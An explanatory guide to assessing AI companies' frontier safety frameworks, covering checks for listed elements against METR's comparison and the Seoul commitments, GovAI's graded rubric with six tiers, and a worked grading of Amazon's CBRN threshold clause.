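# Assessing AI companies' safety frameworks: checking for listed elements and grading quality

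## What a safety framework is and what an assessor can ask of it

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI company sets out how it will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, or its developer might lose control of it. Anthropic published the first such document, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with a Frontier Safety Framework, and other companies have since written their own. Researchers, non-profit organisations and, lately, governments assess these documents from outside, mainly by checking whether a framework contains the items on a list or by grading how well it serves its purpose.

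According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), the purpose of a safety framework is to keep the potential risks of developing and deploying frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose systems) at an acceptable level. The three researchers, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), note that there is no universal standard for what is acceptable, so each developer decides for itself. They define "catastrophic" as at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, a threshold they concede is somewhat arbitrary. An assessor therefore faces a difficulty that a food inspector, for example, does not, because the company being assessed also wrote the standard.

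### The four parts of a framework

Frameworks typically have four parts: risk identification, risk assessment, risk mitigation and risk governance. A short invented clause contains a little of each:

> Before we release a new frontier model, we will test whether it gives people without training in biology meaningful help in making a pathogen. If it does, we will not release it until we have put appropriate safeguards in place. The head of safety reports the result to the chief executive.

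In risk identification, a company works out how its models could lead to catastrophe. It describes threat models, which are plausible routes from a model to a severe harm, and usually turns each into a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. The threshold in the invented clause is meaningful help to an untrained person in making a pathogen. Real thresholds can be similar. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that did much to popularise such frameworks, reproduces OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which is meaningful assistance that enables a novice to create a known threat. OpenAI compares that assistance with the tools available in 2021, while the invented clause gives no baseline.

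Risk assessment means gathering evidence on whether a model has reached a threshold. Companies specify tests (model evaluations) and the results that would show the threshold has been reached. They often try to measure what a person can do with the model that they could not do without it, but Alaga and colleagues judged in 2024 that efforts to tie test results to such real-world abilities were still at an early stage.

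Mitigation covers the safeguards for each level of capability. Some protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model elsewhere. Others restrict what users can get out of a model after release. Mitigation also includes any halting condition, which specifies when the company will stop developing or deploying a model. The invented clause has a halting condition for release but not for development, so the company could keep training the model and using it in-house whatever the test showed.

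Governance covers who carries out the framework, who checks on them, whom the company informs of the results, and how it revises the text. The only governance in the invented clause is one report to the chief executive.

Other bodies divide the same material differently. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* has five parts, because the Forum, an industry association, gives thresholds their own heading. METR uses nine smaller elements. These divisions affect total scores. If every heading carries equal weight, a topic with its own heading counts for more than one that shares a heading.

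### Who publishes frameworks

METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also gives a figure of twelve, but for companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, grades nine companies on evidence up to early June and adds none to METR's list. The Institute found no published framework at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud and told Mistral to publish a full one.

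Any such count depends on what qualifies as a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the index of published documents, has separate notes on two companies outside the twelve. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Six more companies had agreed to publish frameworks under voluntary commitments made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 but had not yet done so.

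The documents change faster than the number of companies that publish them. METR's December 2025 comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic issued version 3.0 in February 2026, two revisions in April and another in May, and METR now lists version 3.4. OpenAI released a second document, a Frontier Governance Framework, on the day the Illinois House passed a bill on frontier AI. An assessor has to record which document and version a finding refers to, or the finding soon becomes impossible to check.

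Companies began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but some are now required to. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require safety frameworks from developers of the largest models.

### Presence, quality and conduct

An assessor reading the invented clause can ask three questions, and the answers can differ: whether the framework contains a given element, whether that element is any good, and whether the company does what it wrote.

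If the assessor's list includes a halting condition for deployment, the assessor can tick that box after a minute's reading, because the clause has one. A second assessor would very probably tick it too.

Grading the element's quality takes longer than checking that it is there. The company gives no measure of "meaningful help", so it could treat almost any test result as falling short. "Appropriate safeguards" is discretionary language, meaning wording that leaves the company free not to act or to decide how little is enough. Amazon's framework, in the excerpts that METR reproduces, also promises "appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold. The test covers only people without training, while a trained biologist might get far more out of the same model. The company also runs the test only before release, and someone could steal the weights earlier. A strict grader would give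 this element a low mark, even though the checker ticked it.

An assessor cannot tell from the clause whether the company follows it. If the company brings its launch forward and releases the model while its biologists are still testing, it has broken its commitment, but the clause still passes the check for presence and still gets a low mark for quality. If the company rewrites the clause to require a numerical pass mark and a test by outside biologists, and then ignores the result, its grade for quality goes up but nobody is safer. Another company might have no such clause, but test every model carefully and hold back the dangerous ones. It would fail the check for presence and could still run less risk than the first company in either case.

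Real assessments show some of the same gaps. In the Future of Life Institute's index, xAI received a D for its safety framework, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which publish none, received D-. The Institute says the two Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect the regulation they work under. The grades were one step apart, although a check for a published document would have passed xAI and failed the other two. METR's table of December 2025 lists xAI as having both capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment. In its July 2026 report, the Institute found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision, and considered the thresholds effectively non-binding as a result. xAI may have changed its text or its practice between the two assessments, so the difference does not prove either assessor wrong, but it is roughly what one would expect when an element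 is present but weak.

The Institute is even harsher about conduct. It found that reassuring public statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their companies' commercial behaviour and stance on legislation, and it called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The Institute was judging public messaging in general and did not find that any of the three companies broke a particular clause, which would take much more specific evidence.

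### Element checks and graded rubrics

An element check records whether a framework contains each item on a list. METR's comparison, for example, shows that nine of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Such a check can describe practice without judging it. METR presents its comparison as insight into current practices and states that indexing a company's document does not endorse its substance. Because METR drew its list from what the policies have in common, a gap in the table shows that a company is unusual, but calling the company deficient requires a further argument that every framework ought to have the missing element. Where a law or a public pledge supplies that argument, the check also judges the company.

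With a graded rubric, an assessor uses described levels to grade or score how well a framework meets each criterion. A criterion is the quality being judged, and an indicator is a more concrete question that helps the assessor judge it. In GovAI's rubric, for instance, the robustness criterion is whether the framework accounts for uncertainties, and one of its indicators is whether the framework contains adequate safety margins. The invented clause has no margin because it requires safeguards only once the model already gives meaningful help. If a test slightly underestimated the model, the safeguards would not be triggered when they were needed. The assessor would weigh that against the other indicators and give robustness a single letter from A to F. Other rubrics use numbers. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve frameworks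 on 65 weighted criteria.

GovAI groups its criteria under three headings that are useful well beyond its own rubric. Effectiveness is whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, so an assessor can judge this without knowing how the company behaves. Adherence is whether the company follows its framework. Assurance is whether outsiders can establish that the framework is effective and that the company follows it. A company that fully followed an excellent framework, but published too little for outsiders to tell, would do well on effectiveness and adherence and badly on assurance.

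A grader who has only the published text can estimate how likely the company is to follow its framework, but cannot determine whether it has done so. The estimate can draw on whether the text names a responsible person, describes internal monitoring, or contains promises that no company could meet with present techniques. Checking actual compliance takes test records, dates and interviews with staff, which is why Alaga and colleagues include an audit with access to confidential information among their suggested methods.

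### Why outsiders should judge frameworks at all

The simplest reason Alaga and colleagues give is that frameworks will have faults. It is extremely difficult to keep the risks of future systems acceptable with high confidence, so we should expect serious shortcomings, especially in early versions. An outside reader may find some of them, as a reviewer does with a scientific paper. The benefit depends on the criticism being specific and on the company acting on it. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that their own rubric gives a sense of what to improve but not how.

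They also expect grades to reward improvement. Many AI companies want to look responsible, and a public grade that people regard as legitimate might set off a "race to the top". The record so far gives this hope limited support. The Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026 was its fourth edition, so the leading companies had been publicly graded for some time. Five of them had published or updated fuller frameworks, but the Institute notes that they did so as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. The grades did not prevent this retreat, though it may have gone further without them.

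The argument from regulation has held up better. In 2024, Alaga and colleagues said that governments might one day require safety frameworks, and that regulators would then need skill in assessing them, which takes time to build. If the law prescribes a specific framework, the regulator has to judge whether the company complies with it. If the law only tells companies to keep risk acceptable, the regulator has the harder task of judging whether the company's own framework achieves that. California has since chosen an approach that *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes as trusting companies to design their own risk management while empowering government bodies to verify their claims about risks and the effectiveness of their practices. Officials cannot verify effectiveness just by checking which sections a framework contains.

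Finally, independent assessments can help the public, most of whom lack the expertise to evaluate a technical policy. A company can exploit that by "safety washing", i.e. claiming that its framework is better than it is, and an independent assessment gives readers something to compare with the claim. A careless or lenient assessment would give the company credit it had not earned, so this argument supports only assessments whose method and evidence others can inspect. Alaga and colleagues argue that governments should have the final say on whether a framework is adequate, with input from academia and civil society, because companies should not "grade their own homework".

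## How to check a framework for listed elements

To check a framework for listed elements, an assessor needs a published framework, a list of elements, and a rule for when an element counts as present. The assessor splits the list into separate questions, looks for a passage in the framework that answers each one, records the passage next to the verdict, and reports the results. This takes little technical knowledge, but a decision at any step can change the results.

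*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a good worked example. Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. The researchers turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each one for every company. They looked for public evidence of what the companies had done, but an assessor can use the same procedure to look for clauses in a safety framework.

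Wang and colleagues took the wording of each question directly from the commitments. One sentence in the seventh commitment, for example, became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, takes steps to advance privacy, and takes steps to protect children. Using the original words keeps the assessor from adding demands that the companies never accepted, but it also carries over any vagueness. Almost any company could claim to advance privacy, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would be enough.

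### Choosing the list and the documents

The meaning of a missing item depends on where the list came from. If a framework lacks an item on METR's list, that shows only that the company is unusual. If the item comes from a list of promises, such as the Seoul commitments, its absence suggests that the company broke a promise. If a government or a group of experts proposed the item, its absence may show only that the company did not take up a suggestion.

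The assessor must also decide which documents to search. METR points out that some companies may cover parts of accountability in separate policies, which a search of the framework alone would miss. Wang and colleagues searched everything the companies had published up to the end of 2024 and left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They thought this fairer because each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. It is defensible to search only the framework or to search more widely, but an assessor should not compare results from the two approaches.

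### The Seoul commitments as a list

Sixteen organisations agreed to the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and four more joined later. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. The signatories also promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France, so publication is also an item to check.

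The first outcome is that companies effectively identify, assess and manage risks, and it covers paragraphs I to V:

- In paragraph I, they promise to assess risks across the life of a model, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- Paragraph II is about thresholds for intolerable risk.
- In paragraph III, they promise to say how they will choose and implement the mitigations that keep risks within those thresholds.
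- Paragraph IV covers what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, they commit not to develop or deploy the model at all.
- In paragraph V, they promise to keep investing in their ability to do all of this.

The second outcome, accountability, has only paragraph VI, in which companies promise to adhere to the first five paragraphs and to assign roles and sufficient resources for doing so. The third outcome, transparency, has paragraphs VII and VIII. Under paragraph VII, companies publish information on implementation, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. Under paragraph VIII, they explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

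Most of these paragraphs contain several promises. Paragraph II has five sentences, and a definition at the end of the document adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Together they give an assessor nine items to check separately.

| Item from paragraph II | What would count as present | What a tick leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds at which severe risk becomes intolerable unless mitigated | A stated level of capability or risk | Whether the level is low enough |
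| Assessment of whether a model has breached them | A described test or procedure | Whether the company carries it out |
| Monitoring of how close a model is to a breach | An earlier warning level, or repeated tests | Whether the warning would come in time |
| Input from trusted actors | A statement of whom the company consulted | Whether the advice had any influence |
| Input from the home government "as appropriate" | A statement that the company consulted it, or why not | Whether consultation was appropriate |
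| Alignment with relevant international agreements | A reference to particular agreements | Whether the thresholds do align, which is a legal question |
| Explanation of how the company decided on the thresholds | Stated reasons | Whether the reasons are good |
| Specific examples of intolerable situations | At least two concrete cases | Whether the cases include the worst ones |
| Thresholds that someone can test (from the closing definitions) | A condition that an outsider could apply | How reliably the test measures the danger |

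A company that publishes only a set of thresholds satisfies the first item and perhaps none of the others. If the assessor had kept paragraph II as a single question, that company might have received the same "yes" as one that satisfied all nine items.

Paragraph IV, for example, covers both development and deployment, which METR records separately. Eleven of the twelve frameworks have conditions for halting at least one of them, but only six have conditions for halting both. An assessor who used a single item called "halting conditions" could report either eleven or six from the same readings.

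Even after splitting, an element check covers only part of what the companies promised. Where they promised to "set out", "articulate" or "explain" something, an assessor can check for it by reading the framework. Other promises concern quality, such as managing risks "effectively", mitigating them "adequately", applying "robust" security controls and assigning "sufficient" resources. An assessor can find the passage about resources, but has to grade it to decide whether the resources are sufficient. The companies also made promises about conduct, such as assessing risks, investing in better methods and adhering to the commitments. A framework can show only that the company says it will do these things.

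To get a usable checklist, the assessor has to drop the words about quality, which makes the list easier to satisfy than the original. It would therefore be wrong to report that a company "meets paragraph II" when the assessor has confirmed only that it sets out thresholds. It is better to keep the dropped words in a separate column for whoever grades the framework later.

Some of the promises are weak as written. "As appropriate" occurs four times in the eight paragraphs, and each time the company can decide that the promise does not apply. In paragraph VIII, companies promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved, so a company can keep that promise by writing that none are.

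### METR's nine common elements

METR built its list from the frameworks themselves. In August 2024, METR described what the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks had in common. In March 2025, it looked for the same components in nine newer frameworks. The December 2025 edition accounts for updated frameworks, keeps the nine elements, and prints related passages from California's law and the European Union's code of practice next to them. The table below gives shortened definitions and METR's December findings.

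| Element | Short definition | Present in | Not found in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Capabilities that would pose severe risk and require new mitigations | 9 of 12 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Model weight security | Measures against unauthorised access to the weights | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment mitigations | Measures against unauthorised use of dangerous capabilities | 12 | None |
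| Conditions for halting deployment | Commitments to stop deploying if dangerous capabilities emerge before mitigations are ready | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | The same commitment for further development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full capability elicitation | Testing that does not underestimate what the model can do | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
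| Timing and frequency of evaluations | Concrete timelines for when and how often to test | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight of how the company carries out the policy | 12 | None |
| Updating over time | Intention to update periodically, with a procedure for doing so | 12 | None |

Of the 108 entries, 89 are "present". Some of this apparent agreement comes from how METR made the list. METR took the nine elements from the three original frameworks, so the fact that those frameworks contain all nine is not evidence that they are good. Companies that wrote their frameworks later could also read the earlier ones first, so some of the agreement may be imitation.

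A list made this way also leaves out anything the first three companies did not share. For example, the Seoul commitments call for companies to explain how they decided on their thresholds, but METR's list does not include this. If all three companies had overlooked something important, a check against METR's list would not reveal it.

The gaps also need careful interpretation. Cohere's and NVIDIA's frameworks account for nine of the nineteen gaps, and METR notes that both emphasise risks in particular domains instead of focusing solely on catastrophic risk. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem with the White House commitments, in which companies that largely do not develop models had promised to protect model weights. An assessor can record such cases as "not applicable" and give a reason, as long as the company does not choose the label.

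METR describes its comparison as "descriptive, not prescriptive", says that it does not represent METR's recommendations, and warns that it may have overlooked relevant elements. METR indexes the documents without endorsing them, and hopes that easy access will encourage comparison and critique. Citing the table as a list of frameworks that pass therefore adds a judgement that METR declined to make.

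The table is also getting old. The latest edition METR lists is dated 9 December 2025, although its list of updates runs into November 2026. The entries on halting are probably the least reliable now, because the Future of Life Institute reported in 2026 that companies were retreating from pledges to pause. An assessor who needs current findings has to repeat the check on the latest versions of the frameworks.

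### Setting a rule for "present"

Two careful readers can agree on what a passage says and still disagree on whether it counts. The assessor should settle this before reading the frameworks, because it is tempting to be lenient with a company that has done well so far. There are at least three possible rules:

- **Loose rule:** any passage on the subject counts.
- **Commitment rule:** the company has to say that it will do the thing, in words that do not leave it free to do otherwise.
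- **Definition rule:** the passage has to contain every part of the definition in the list.

NVIDIA's entry for halting development depends on which rule applies. The passage that METR reproduces mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", which meets the loose rule but not the commitment rule, because NVIDIA does not say that it will pause or what would make a pause necessary. Google DeepMind's entry is less clear. The company gives examples of conditions under which a model's risk would be acceptable for further development, but does not say in the passage that development stops if they are not met. Anthropic, OpenAI, Magic, Meta, G42 and Microsoft all state that they will or must stop or pause in specified circumstances. Under a strict version of the commitment rule, the count for halting development would fall from eight to six.

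The definition rule would lower the count for accountability from twelve to at most ten. METR defines this element as intentions to implement both internal and external oversight. In the passages METR reproduces, Naver describes a research centre, a working group and the board, and NVIDIA describes its own risk teams. Neither passage mentions external oversight.

An early draft of xAI's framework shows how little the loose rule can require. In March 2025, METR recorded capability thresholds as present in the draft. The draft proposed benchmarks but gave the limits as "X%" with example figures, and xAI said it intended to set the thresholds in a future version. Recording them as present is fair in a survey of the topics that companies address, but would be misleading in a check on whether companies have thresholds.

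The commitment rule is usually the best default. The loose rule gives credit for raising a subject, and results under the definition rule depend heavily on how the definition is worded. The commitment rule counts "will" and "must" but not "may" and "could". Companies also write "should", "aim to" and "intend to", so the assessor has to decide in advance whether these count. Naver, for instance, writes that it "should only deploy" systems whose safeguards have proven effective.

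Assessors also need a rule for when to count an element as absent. Wang and colleagues gave a score of 0 both when they found no relevant document and when they found one with too little evidence. This keeps scoring simple, but the two cases call for different responses from the company. An assessor can record "no passage found" and "passage found but insufficient" separately and still count both as absent.

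METR's two latest editions allow a rough test of how stable such judgements are. METR's index lists no updates for eight of the twelve frameworks, which leaves 72 entries where the text apparently stayed the same between March and December 2025. METR changed four of these entries from absent to present: deployment mitigations at Cohere, evaluation timing at Meta, and both halting development and accountability at NVIDIA. It may have found passages it had missed the first time, or it may have become more generous. The other 68 entries, about 94%, did not change. Two independent teams would probably agree less often, since METR produced both editions and could start from its earlier answers.

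### Finding and recording the passage

Companies use different words for the same thing. METR's "capability threshold" is a "Critical Capability Level" at Google DeepMind and a "risk threshold" at Meta, so a search for one phrase will miss some thresholds. Wang and colleagues first collected each company's main documents by hand. They then used a language model to search for further evidence on each question for each company, and they themselves checked the sources it returned. This is sensible because the model's search can reduce omissions while people still decide what counts.

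The assessor should read the whole framework even after finding a passage. For example, under halting deployment, METR reproduces text from OpenAI's framework saying that an internal advisory group can find safeguards inadequate and recommend alternatives, while OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can accept remaining risks. On its own, this would hardly pass the commitment rule. But under capability thresholds, METR reproduces a much firmer sentence from the same framework, in which OpenAI says it does not deploy models above its High threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. The assessor should record both passages, because reading only the first would lead them to underrate the commitment, and reading only the second would hide the fact that leadership can accept remaining risks.

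An entry for NVIDIA might look like this:

The record for "conditions for halting development" cites page 14 of *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, gives the date of the copy, and quotes the passage "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". It marks the element as present under the loose rule but absent under the commitment rule, because the passage contains no trigger and no promise to pause. It also notes that no other passages were found.

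A second person should make the same judgement without seeing the first person's answer. If the two disagree, they should record the disagreement as well as the final verdict, because frequent disagreement on one item usually means it needs rewording. Wang and colleagues used disagreements among their scorers to develop more specific criteria.

The report should show the individual entries as well as a total. For example, Google DeepMind and G42 both have capability thresholds, but METR lists five areas of risk in Google DeepMind's framework (weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misaligned models) and only two in G42's (biological threats and offensive cybersecurity). A reader worried about loss of control needs that detail, which a tick for "capability thresholds" does not provide.

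### An early check: the UK's 42 practices

Outsiders tried this kind of assessment before most companies had a framework. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published on 27 October, shortly before the first AI Safety Summit, set out nine processes, from responsible capability scaling to audits of training data, each with several practices. Some companies already followed some of these practices, while other practices were still ideas in academia and civil society. The list could therefore include practices that no company followed, which METR's method rules out.

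The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) called most of the government's nine requests fine but found some things glaringly missing, such as independent risk assessment. The government's list did mention independent audits as an example of external verification, so the dispute is partly about how much prominence independent assessment deserved.

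Six companies published their safety policies on the same day as the UK government's list of practices. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues report that 15 researchers compared these policies with the 42 practices they counted in the list. They gave a company two points for meeting a practice, one for "maybe" and none for failing. At least two people assigned and checked each score. The companies' totals ranged from 48% to 82%.

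The middle score, "maybe", made the results harder to interpret. A company with "maybe" on all 42 practices would get 50%, and so would a company that clearly met 21 and failed the other 21. The first company may only need to write more clearly, whereas the second would need to adopt 21 more practices.

Two companies lost points for citing unfinished policies. Google DeepMind said that it was still preparing its policy on capability scaling, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's policy, which OpenAI had not finished. The deductions seem right, because planning to write a policy is not the same as having one. Anthropic lost points on training data because the reviewers thought it had misread the question as being only about user data. A gap of that kind may reflect the wording of the question more than the company's practices.

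Every company met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, but the reviewers suggested that its wording might be too broad or vague. The same may be true of the three elements that METR found in all twelve frameworks. One of these is updating. Cohere says it will update its framework as it develops new best practices, while Microsoft promises an explicit discussion of possible improvements every six months. METR counts the element as present in both frameworks, although its definition includes a procedure for updating and only Microsoft's passage contains one.

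The review's greatest weakness is that Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues treated all 42 practices on the government's list as best practice and reported that companies were failing to meet that standard. The government had called its document a "potential menu" and said that it was not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies. The reviewers may well have been right that companies ought to follow these practices, but they needed to argue for each one, because the government's list did not include such arguments. They did publish their spreadsheet, so readers could enter different scores and see how the totals changed.

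### What an element check rewards

An element check favours frameworks that cover many subjects. A company that writes one firm sentence on each of METR's nine elements does better than a company that treats five of them thoroughly and leaves out the rest. The check also favours familiar structure, because a framework with the usual headings is easier to search and the assessor is less likely to miss something in it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues made a small complaint that Anthropic's answers were harder to analyse because they were spread over several web pages.

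Publication counts for even more, because the assessor gives no credit for what a company does in private. In the White House study, the average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had weak security, but Wang and colleagues accept that a company may have good security reasons for not describing its defences, so the low scores partly reflect what companies didn't publish. Rewarding publication therefore makes more sense for checking whether companies have kept a promise to be transparent than for judging how well they protect their models.

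The method's main advantage is that it takes little work. METR's comparison of twelve frameworks takes 108 judgements, and each requires only a passage to judge and a rule to apply. Others can repeat the comparison when a company changes its text, and comparing METR's two editions suggests that they will get the same result for most entries.

Results are also easy to dispute. A company that thinks an assessor has overlooked a commitment can reply with the page and the sentence. Critics can likewise cite the text to argue that a commitment was wrongly credited. For example, anyone can read the passage behind NVIDIA's entry on halting development. People can agree on whether that entry should stand without settling how dangerous NVIDIA's models are or how much risk is acceptable.

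## How to grade a framework's quality

A grader has to take a position on questions that an element check leaves open, such as how dangerous a model might be and whether a safeguard is strong enough. There are two detailed grading methods. Alaga and colleagues at GovAI propose letter grades on seven broad criteria. Stelling and colleagues' 2026 revision of their study for SaferAI, now titled *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, gives percentages on 65 narrow criteria. Narrow criteria make the grader's judgements easier to check, but a framework can do well on many of them without anyone having determined whether it would actually work. Broad criteria leave the grader free to consider that question.

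### GovAI's criteria and indicators

GovAI's three categories (effectiveness, adherence and assurance) roughly follow the three outcomes of the Seoul commitments. This gives an assessor somewhere to put the words about quality that a Seoul checklist leaves out. Whether a company manages risks "effectively" is a matter for the credibility criterion, for example, and whether it assigns "sufficient" resources comes under feasibility. The full rubric has seven criteria and 21 indicators:

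| Category | Criterion | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | **Credibility:** how likely the framework, if followed, is to keep risk acceptable | Clear causal pathways to acceptable risk; empirical evidence for them; agreement among relevant experts |
| Effectiveness | **Robustness:** whether the framework accounts for uncertainties | Safety margins; redundancies; stress testing; revisions |
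| Adherence | **Feasibility:** how difficult the commitments are to meet | Difficulty of the commitments; in-house competence; resources the company allocates |
| Adherence | **Compliance:** how likely the company is to keep its commitments | Ownership; incentives; monitoring; oversight |
| Adherence | **Empowerment:** whether the staff who carry out the framework have the means to do so | Access to resources; autonomy |
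| Assurance | **Transparency:** whether outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them | Clarity; comprehensiveness; rationales |
| Assurance | **External scrutiny:** whether third parties examine the framework | Expert review of its effectiveness; audits of its implementation |

The paper's overview table mistakenly repeats the question about comprehensiveness under clarity. The question there should be whether the commitments are clear, so anyone who copies the indicators from the table will need to correct that line.

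Credibility is the hardest criterion to grade. It depends partly on the causal pathway, which is the argument that a framework's threat models, thresholds, tests and safeguards together lead to acceptable risk. Suppose a company tests whether its model can answer written questions about pathogens, and restricts the model if it can. If would-be attackers fail mostly because they lack laboratory skill, the test measures the wrong thing, and the argument fails even though the framework has all its parts. Alaga and colleagues give more weight to experiments and case studies than to expert agreement, because experts may share a bias. They also expect that scientific evidence will often not exist yet.

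Alaga and colleagues grade a framework's credibility by whether it would keep risk acceptable, not by how it compares with other frameworks. A framework that follows every current best practice can still get a low grade if those practices would not keep risk acceptable, so every company could deserve a D at once. They allow that the ideal framework might rule out training frontier models until someone can formally verify that the models are safe. METR's comparison, by contrast, takes its list of elements from the companies' own documents.

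The robustness indicators cover the possibility that some part of the framework is wrong. A company can leave a safety margin by adding safeguards before a model reaches the threshold, or by using stronger safeguards than it thinks necessary. It can build in redundancy by using several complementary methods to find or reduce the same risk, so that one failure is not enough to cause a disaster. It might also stress test the framework by listing worst-case scenarios and checking whether the framework would protect against each. These measures take money and time, and Alaga and colleagues tell graders to consider whether the extra protection is worth it.

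The three adherence criteria (feasibility, compliance and empowerment) can conflict with credibility. A company that promised to prove mathematically that each of its models was safe might do very well on credibility, which is judged on the assumption that the company follows its framework. It would do badly on feasibility, because nobody knows how to produce such a proof. A more modest promise might do well on feasibility but badly on credibility. Compliance is whether staff will do what the framework requires, which depends on clear responsibilities, rewards and penalties, internal checks, and oversight, preferably by people who aren't doing the work. Empowerment is whether those staff are able to act, for instance without interference from a product team that wants to launch.

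Resources appear under both feasibility and empowerment. Alaga and colleagues distinguish the resources a company allocates from those its staff can access, since bureaucracy can keep people from using a generous budget. A grader who misses this distinction will mark a company down twice for the same shortage.

For transparency, Alaga and colleagues want descriptions complete enough for a third party to carry out the framework independently, as a scientist should be able to replicate a study from its methods section. For external scrutiny, they want independent experts to review the framework when the company drafts it and at every update, and auditors to check its implementation regularly, perhaps once a year.

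### The six tiers

A framework gets a grade from A to F on each criterion. The grade depends on how far the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes.

| Tier | Satisfies the criterion | Room for improvement | Effort relative to the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fully | Marginal | Clearly commensurate |
| B | Mostly | Minor areas | Appears commensurate |
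| C | In its core aspects | Notable areas | Just short of commensurate |
| D | Partially | Major areas | Not commensurate |
| E | Minimally | Weaknesses that call overall quality into question | Clearly not commensurate |
| F | Not at all | Almost every part | Far from commensurate |

The tiers are defined as if these three things rise and fall together, and often they will. But a company could work hard on safeguards against loss of control and still have none that work, because the necessary science doesn't exist. Its effort might belong in tier B and its result in tier E. Alaga and colleagues do not say which should determine the grade. For the effectiveness criteria, it seems best to grade the result and mention the effort in a comment, because effort does not protect anyone if the safeguard fails.

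Alaga and colleagues recommend grading the seven criteria rather than the 21 indicators, because grading every indicator would often take too long. For METR's twelve frameworks, this means 84 grades per grader instead of 252. They also advise against giving only one grade per category or per framework, because too much detail would be lost. In their table of invented sample grades, one framework has an A for transparency and a D for credibility, a difference that a single overall grade would hide.

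### Grading a clause from Amazon's framework

Stelling and colleagues quote Amazon's full threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches the threshold if it gives non-experts "material uplift" that would let them reliably make and use such a weapon. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using the model, and Amazon measures it against what public research and other tools already offer. The example below grades this clause on transparency alone. A real grade would cover all of Amazon's commitments.

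The clause has some strengths. It makes clear whose abilities matter, what those people would have to be able to do, and what Amazon compares the model with. Amazon also explains that a controlled trial can measure uplift by comparing people with and without access to the model.

However, Amazon does not say how much uplift is "material", so two readers could disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold in the same trial. The threshold also covers four very different kinds of weapon, and Stelling and colleagues found it unclear why Amazon had chosen this level of risk as unacceptable. The clause therefore has a serious gap under each of the three transparency indicators.

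The clause gets a D. A C requires meeting the core of the criterion, which for a transparent threshold is that outsiders can tell when a model has crossed it, and here they can't. An E would be too harsh because Amazon specifies the person, the task and the baseline.

An invented rewrite shows what a B might look like:

> A model reaches our threshold for biological weapons if, in a controlled trial, people without biological training who use it complete at least twice as many of the steps in Annex A as people who use only the internet. If the trial is inconclusive, we act as if the model has reached the threshold. Annex B explains why we chose these steps and this ratio. We have separate thresholds for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

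The list of steps and the ratio would be enough for a C, because an outsider could now apply the threshold to a trial result. The separate thresholds, the rule for inconclusive trials and the published reasons raise the clause to a B. It falls short of an A because it doesn't state how many people took part or how long they had, and a third party would need to know both to run the trial. Some of that information could help an attacker, so a company may have a good reason to stop at B.

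The rewritten clause gets a better grade, but a factor of two may still be the wrong threshold. If a much smaller advantage would let a novice succeed, the clause would be clear but would still let a dangerous model through. A grader would have to account for that under credibility.

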